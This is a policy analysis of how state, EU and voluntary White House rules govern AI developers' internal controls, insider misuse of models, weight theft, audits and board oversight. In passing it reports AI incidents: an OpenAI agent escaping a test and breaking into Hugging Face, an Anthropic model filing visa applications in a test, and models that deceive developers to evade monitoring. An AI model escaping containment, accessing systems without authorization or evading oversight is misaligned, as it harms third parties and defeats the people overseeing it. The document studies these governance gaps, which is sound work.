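A chief executive who secretly uses a model against a regulator might break laws on hacking, fraud or blackmail, depending on how the model is used. Directors of any Delaware corporation, private or listed, must make a good-faith effort to oversee its legal compliance, and OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general give its safety committee another basis for asking questions. But none of the laws in the table requires a general record of what executives do with models. An executive at a defense contractor could avoid the required logs by using the model on a research system that holds no military information.

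## What do AI laws require inside the company?

AI laws treat OpenAI and its listed rivals alike, because whether they apply depends on the computing power behind a model, the risk it poses or the developer's revenue. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed one. All four laws require developers to address the theft of model weights by their own staff, and the three state laws also cover the dangers of using models inside the company. But none requires a general log of how staff use models, and only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude most of what an executive could do with a model.

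### Which companies the state laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). As a rough illustration, 30,000 chips each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that threshold in a little over three months.

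Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about 26 times that. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a big group can't avoid these duties by putting its AI research in a small subsidiary. xAI's revenue, for example, counts together with SpaceX's.

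New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, so going public in 2027 would not change OpenAI's main duties under any of the three laws.

### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", so the framework has to address threats from employees as well as hackers. It must also cover the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework, and how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

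SB 53 lets each developer decide what goes in its framework. A company can choose fairly weak protections for its model weights, as long as it describes them and does what it describes. This resembles the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule, but SB 53 goes further because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. A materially false or misleading statement about following the framework is also a violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

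If a developer's framework promises that software will record every staff session with an unreleased model and that the security team will read a sample each month, keeping that log becomes a legal duty for the company. If the chief executive had the log switched off, the company would be in breach. It could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and outsiders might question the decision. Because specific promises become binding, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague, as they do with the SEC's disclosure rules. The law also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

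Developers also have to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, but not on models that only their own staff use. For internal use, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They are the closest SB 53 comes to outside supervision of internal use, but they summarize the company's own assessment and needn't describe who used a model or for what.

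SB 53 gives directors a source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. Large developers must have an internal channel through which certain employees can anonymously report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the person who made the report every month. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it doesn't have to share an allegation with the officer or director accused. A complaint about the chief executive could therefore reach the rest of the board. This channel suits an AI developer's needs better than the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints procedure, which covers accounting and auditing.

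Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, can use the channel, so an ordinary engineer who noticed a problem would not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed who could use the law's protections. The state's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it doesn't give them the anonymous channel to the board.

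The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $1 million every 15 minutes. A finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably harm the company more than the fine.

### The first year of SB 53

Most large developers had published voluntary frameworks before the law took effect. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's text, but found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI sabotage or loss of control over AI. xAI dated its framework 31 December, the day before the duty began.

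In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first serious accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, the wording of a framework can decide whether a company broke the law. California does not appear to have sought a penalty in this case or any other under SB 53.

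The break-in at Hugging Face in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test, showed a larger gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to it, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. An incident counts if it involves one of the following:

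- unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behavior.

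Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and breaking into another company isn't the same as deceiving one's developer.

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report some thefts of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, and to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 followed the next year. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

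Defenders of SB 53 say further steps were always meant to follow it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that SB 53 produces evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own practices and letting government check their claims. The report also says California needs better ways to evaluate developers and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, though the report's recommendations would mean more scrutiny for both companies.

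From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymized and aggregated form. This will give the public a little more information, but the first report could be very short because the definition of an incident is narrow.

### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for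 a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

The amendments made a change that is more important for internal control by removing unauthorized use of a model from the list of reportable incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had required developers to report theft of a model's weights and "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if these gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still listed unauthorized use as reportable in January 2026. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has California's four kinds of incident instead. The original bill would have covered a staff member's misuse of a model, at least if it was dangerous enough, but such misuse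 doesn't obviously fit any of the four kinds in the final law.

The remaining requirements are mostly those of SB 53, with a stronger regulator. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law at the developers' expense.

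The office can also make rules, and the law specifically allows it to consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. It could plausibly ask developers how they record internal use, but a rule requiring them to keep a usage log would be easier to challenge, because the law's wording is about reporting and publication.

The law has no whistleblower section and doesn't require an outside audit. But the office may pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then compare what a developer told each of them.

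New York requires slightly more disclosure from private companies than from listed ones. Every large developer must register and name its owners. A private developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years, while a listed developer need only list owners of 50% or more. Illinois has the same rule. Larger shareholders in listed companies already have to identify themselves to the SEC, so the stricter rule for private companies mainly fills a gap. Developers give the information to the regulator, which isn't required to publish it.

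New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September, and Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, and that registration is open. The AI office will need more than the one full-time employee it had in September before it can do much with what six very large companies send it.

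### The outside audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, copies most of SB 53, including the anonymous channel and the quarterly reports to directors. It also requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main difference from California and New York. The whistleblower and registration duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later.

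The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. Of the state laws, this comes closest to the auditor's attestation under Sarbanes-Oxley, though it concerns safety rather than accounts. It may also take effect before the companies' first attestations are due. If OpenAI listed in April 2027, its first attestation would be due in March 2029, more than a year after the Illinois duty begins. If the SEC adopts its proposal to delay attestations, the gap will be much wider for SpaceX and Anthropic.

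The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

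These audits may provide less assurance than financial audits, at least at first. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls". The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession wrote those for financial statements, and no comparable standards exist for judging whether a lab has contained a model. Nobody inspects these auditors as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, and the law doesn't require the auditor to report to the board, so management could be the only reader of the full report. The state has a right to see the report on request, but the developer can redact it.

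Still, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to outside verification. The record of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests such checks are worth having.

California may follow with the proposed Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). An auditor working inside the company could see how staff use a model from week to week, rather than depending on the company's records during a yearly visit.

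### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whatever the developer's revenue. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and the hardware they run on. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

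A *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It is voluntary, but companies that sign can rely on it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Other companies have to show this another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

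The safety and security chapter is much more specific about insiders than SB 53. A signatory must set a security goal that specifies the threats it is defending against, including insiders. For unreleased weights, it should keep a register of every device and place that holds them, limit access to the people and software that need it, and review that access at least every six months. It should also run background checks on people who could reach the weights. A signatory may use other measures instead if they achieve the same aim.

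The chapter also divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company. The board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how management handles the risk, and named executives are responsible for managing it. A manager who isn't responsible for the core business, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives. An internal audit function or its equivalent gives the board assurance that the process works. Most of this would be familiar to an accountant, and it is the fullest description of internal control in any AI rule that applies to these companies.

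Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. These evaluators test the model's capabilities but don't check how staff use it.

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

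The Commission appears not to have fined any frontier developer in the first four months. That isn't surprising, since it must first send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. But without a fine, nobody yet knows how closely the AI Office will look at things like who can open a model's weight files.

The Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market. A developer that plans to release a model must manage its risks during development too, but a model kept purely for internal use can fall outside the rules entirely.

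### Logs, audits and boards compared

| Law | Usage log | Outside audit | Report to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No, though the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors | Only complaints from certain staff, each quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | No | Yes, each year from 2028 | Only complaints from certain staff, each quarter |
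| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | No, but controls and reviews of access to unreleased weights | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Yes, on how well the company manages systemic risk |

The EU AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, require automatic records of what the system does. But those rules are meant to protect the people a system makes decisions about, and they would not normally cover an executive's private sessions with a general model.

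### Copied weights

California's SB 53 requires OpenAI's framework to describe how the company guards against theft of unreleased model weights, such as an engineer copying them and selling them to a foreign company. If OpenAI ignored its own measures, the state could fine it.

OpenAI would have to tell California about a theft of its model weights only if somebody died or was injured as a result, which might happen years after the theft. New York and Illinois have the same gap. Their deadlines are shorter, but they start only once the theft counts as an incident. Under the SEC's four-day rule, a listed developer would have to disclose the theft if it was material to investors, even if nobody was hurt.

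The EU code is stricter. It requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of them, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI signed the code, so if a model it meant to release in Europe were stolen, it would have to tell the AI Office even when it wouldn't have to tell California. Meta, unlike OpenAI, didn't sign the code but does have to tell its investors about a material theft.

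SB 53 defines a critical safety incident inconsistently. The definition in its whistleblower part is broader than the one for reporting, and also includes theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, which can be intangible. The law therefore protects, as a covered employee, someone whose job is to prevent such thefts, even when the company has no duty to report them.

### The unlogged insider

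The state laws cover internal use, and their definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risk from a developer's "use" of a model. At first sight, they therefore seem well suited to the case of a chief executive who uses an unreleased model to plan a campaign against a regulator.

The definition then sets two further conditions. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. And the model must be doing one of three things:

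- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The smear campaign fails both conditions because nobody dies and the model does exactly what its user wants. Much larger abuses would also fail the second condition. If an executive personally directs a model through a cyberattack, the attack falls outside the definition because the executive is supervising the model. The same attack could fall inside it if the model acted alone. The legislators were worried about AI that escapes human control. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, describes nearly the opposite danger, in which AI obeys a few people too well.

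An employee who used a model to design a pathogen would still create a catastrophic risk under all three laws, and so might an executive who had a group of agents attack a rival's network without supervision. A developer that took those possibilities seriously would want to know what its staff were doing with its models, and a usage log is the obvious tool. But the laws let each company decide how to assess and manage the risk, and it may decide that access controls are enough.

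The EU code comes closer to covering this case. Signatories must consider the systemic risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes using AI to distort the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A campaign to discredit a regulator could qualify. A signatory that analyzed this risk honestly might conclude that its own senior staff could cause it, and that it needed a record of what they did. But the code doesn't spell this out, and a company could easily consider only manipulation by its customers. If the executive kept the model in-house and never meant to release it, the code might not apply at all.

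From 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask how a developer would know if a senior person misused an unreleased model. If the developer wouldn't know, the auditor could call that a weakness in its internal controls and recommend a log. The developer would not have to adopt the recommendation, but the weakness could appear in the published copy of the auditor's report unless the developer had grounds to redact it.

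### Whether Congress will override the states

Much of this depends on whether the state laws survive. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December that year President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws standing in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

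The states kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed her bill days later, and Illinois enacted its law the following July despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress had been unwilling to pass anything similar (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). State lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Because developers sell the same models everywhere, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

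The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let a developer meet a comparable federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its law only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

Congress has considered several bills, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, is more relevant to insiders because it would protect employees, not just safety staff, who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from the development, deployment or use of AI. An engineer at a private developer who discovered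 that an executive was misusing a model would have a better claim under this bill than under SB 53. Neither bill appears to have become law.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

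A company that must comply with three state laws has an obvious interest in replacing them with one federal law, and that isn't a bad aim in itself. Until Congress acts, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The wording of any federal override of state laws will matter a great deal for internal controls. If a federal law displaced the Illinois act before 2028 without requiring audits itself, OpenAI would lose the only yearly outside review of its safety controls that any American statute is currently set to require.

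## What does the White House Accord add, and can anyone enforce it?

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Each company promised to control its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The structure closely resembles Sarbanes-Oxley, but it covers the safety of models instead of the accuracy of accounts, and it treats OpenAI the same as its listed rivals. No law backs the accord, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. It also deals mostly with models that act in unintended ways, so its controls would probably not catch an executive who misuses a model that works as intended.

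### Who wrote it and who signed

The companies largely wrote the Accord themselves. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He sent round a draft, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped win support for it. Two people who knew about the meeting told Politico that administration officials also helped shape the text.

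Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Microsoft must still obey the public-company rules and the state AI laws.

### How the four layers would work

The accord is about a page long, and most of its text appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Its first layer is a set of controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. Capabilities are what a model can do, and alignment is whether it does what its developer intends. Areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models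 don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents.

Suppose a developer is testing a model that can write and run software. One of the developer's controls is an alarm that should go off whenever the model tries to reach a computer outside the test environment. The internal team stages 50 such attempts, finds that the alarm missed three, and makes sure the engineers fix it. The outside auditor stages its own attempts and sends the results to the board committee. The committee asks whether a model got out of the test environment while the alarm was faulty.

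| Layer | What the company promises | Closest rule for public companies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models in training and deployment | Section 404(a), on controls over financial reporting | No officer has to publish an assessment of the controls |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | The NYSE's internal audit rule | The team may report to the managers who run the controls |
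| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Section 404(b), on the auditor's attestation | No auditing standard and no public opinion |
| Board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and see that the company fixes problems | Section 301, on the audit committee | The committee need not choose the auditor |

The Accord goes further than section 404 in one respect: the company is expected to fix controls that don't work, not just report on them.

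### What Sarbanes-Oxley has and the Accord lacks

The Accord's most serious omission is a standard-setter. Financial auditors have the PCAOB, but the Accord's signatories have only promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, each company can decide what counts as "robust" controls. An alarm that misses three attempts in 50 might pass at one developer and fail at another.

The Accord doesn't define "independent" either. Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from keeping a client's books or designing its financial systems while it audits them. The firm must replace an audit's lead partner after five years, and it can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Nothing in the Accord stops a developer from hiring the firm that built its monitoring software to judge whether the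 software works.

Outsiders may never learn what the auditor found, since the report goes to the board committee and the Accord doesn't require the company to publish even a summary. Management could also replace an auditor whose findings it disliked, because the Accord doesn't reserve that decision for the committee.

The executives who signed the Accord took on little personal risk. Unlike the certifications that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, a signature on the Accord carries no criminal penalty, and nobody has to sign again to confirm that the company kept its promises. A company that did nothing would owe no fine. Even the audited reports required by Sarbanes-Oxley often miss failing controls, so there is little reason to expect much from the Accord.

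### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on dates with them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

| Date | Commitment | What remains open |
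|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whom the team reports to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the full controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the standards are good enough |
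| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

Only the last commitment is hedged. The White House said each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have standards for the auditor to test against. The standards are due on the same day as the committee's first review, so the committee may have little to examine beyond staffing and plans.

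*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Faisal writes for a small technology site, so this needs confirmation. If it is true, Microsoft, which helped found the Forum in 2023, could influence standards it hasn't promised to follow.

None of the six appears to have named its auditor or published its minimum standards by 6 December. Their public reactions mostly date from the signing. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the Accord "a start", and Amodei said how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Huang said "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company a day after it halted the rollout of a new model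 over safety concerns.

Some companies have less to do than others. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators. Alphabet's risk and compliance committee and Meta's risk and strategy committee might take on the board's role if their members are independent. When SpaceX listed, only its audit committee was made up entirely of independent directors. OpenAI could use its business's audit and risk committee, but the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is better suited to the work.

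### Pressure without penalties

The Accord is "morally binding", as Trump put it, rather than legally binding. The task force has no power of its own to fine a company for breaking it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

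The task force does put some pressure on companies. In October its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards).

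The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on risks that include "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report could lead to firmer rules, though none came up at the October meeting.

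Some task force members have real power in their other jobs. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and Michael's department buys AI. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk showed how much an agency can do to a developer without any law on AI safety. Companies may therefore take the deadlines seriously. But officials can use this pressure selectively and for reasons unrelated to safety, and companies the administration favors have less to fear from it.

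Companies can also accidentally make their promises enforceable, for instance by copying them into the frameworks they publish under California's SB 53 or by telling investors that they comply.

Critics object to relying on voluntary promises. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues also report that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised.

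The record on earlier promises gives the critics some support. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments. The average score was a little over half the possible marks. On the promise to protect model weights, which specifically mentioned insider threats, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights, so the true record may be better. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is, and they have the same problem with the Accord.

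The Accord's defenders value speed and flexibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university as Jia, told the Associated Press that the Accord is meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Accord went from idea to signed text in about a week, and its first deadlines fall three months later. By comparison, no company needed an auditor's opinion on its controls under Sarbanes-Oxley until late 2004, though Congress passed the law in July 2002. Illinois won't require its first safety audits until 2028.

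Speed is a good reason to have begun with a voluntary agreement, especially when nobody has settled how to test whether a lab can contain its models. But it is a weaker reason to stop there, because binding rules can also adapt if the law leaves the details to a standard-setter. The PCAOB replaced its first standard for auditing controls after about three years because companies found it too costly, and Congress didn't have to amend the Act. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in time.

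### Misbehaving models and misbehaving staff

The Accord covers what models can do and whether they do what their developers want. It doesn't mention employees who misuse a model, limits on who may use one, or the theft of model weights, so an engineer who copied the weights of an unreleased model would break none of its provisions. Its list of areas to monitor includes cybersecurity, but as a skill a model might have, not as a duty to secure the company's files.

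The text is even further from covering an executive who has an unreleased model plan a campaign against a regulator. The model is doing what its user asks, and the campaign involves no pathogen, chemical or intrusion, so none of the named areas applies. The company could also argue that "deployment" means release to customers and doesn't cover private use inside the company. Because the list of areas is open-ended, a company could choose to include misuse by its own staff, but nothing in the text encourages it to.

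If the executive has the model look for flaws in a rival's network, the Accord comes a little closer to prohibiting this. The company promised that its models would not access systems "in unintended ways", and the board presumably didn't intend this use. But the executive did, and the Accord doesn't specify whose intentions count.

The monitoring could help more than the wording. A company has to record what its models do to notice that one has broken into something by mistake, and those records would usually show who started the job. A developer that took the first layer seriously would therefore build much of a usage log while trying to catch rogue models. The log would be most useful when a model acts on other computers. A conversation about how to ruin a regulator's reputation doesn't set off a network alarm, and a company could exclude its senior staff's sessions from monitoring without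 breaking its promise. Even monitoring meant to catch misbehaving models can have gaps, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### The evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories had outsiders working in their companies before the deadlines came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them.

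| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

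Anthropic compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Their daily work is similar, but METR's staff don't have the examiners' authority. A bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Either arrangement might count as the Accord's third layer, because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator usually tests what a model can do or how it behaves, while an auditor checks whether the company's controls work. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with excellent tests of its models, even if no one checked who is allowed to use them.

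Someone with an employee's access still can't see what a chief executive asked a model last month if the company kept no record. But METR's staff could notice that the record is missing and publish that finding, and Anthropic could hardly call it a trade secret. A financial auditor would have no reason to check for such a record. Six people can't examine everything at a company of Anthropic's size, so whether METR checks will depend on how it chooses to use its time.

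### Proposals for firmer audits

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for the Accord's second layer three years earlier. His paper *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, first circulated in 2023, proposes a team that assesses the company's risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior managers. Companies in other industries commonly divide risk management into three lines. At an AI developer, the engineers who build a model would manage its risks day to day, a risk or compliance team would support and challenge them, and internal auditors would check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

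Schuett thinks such a team could find risk practices that don't work, inform directors more accurately than managers would, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that it would slow the company down, could be captured by senior managers, and would be only as good as its staff. The Accord's "internal team" could be an audit function of this kind, but it could equally be a few engineers who report to the head of research. That choice determines whether an engineer who suspects the chief executive of misusing a model would be complaining to the board or to one of the chief executive's subordinates.

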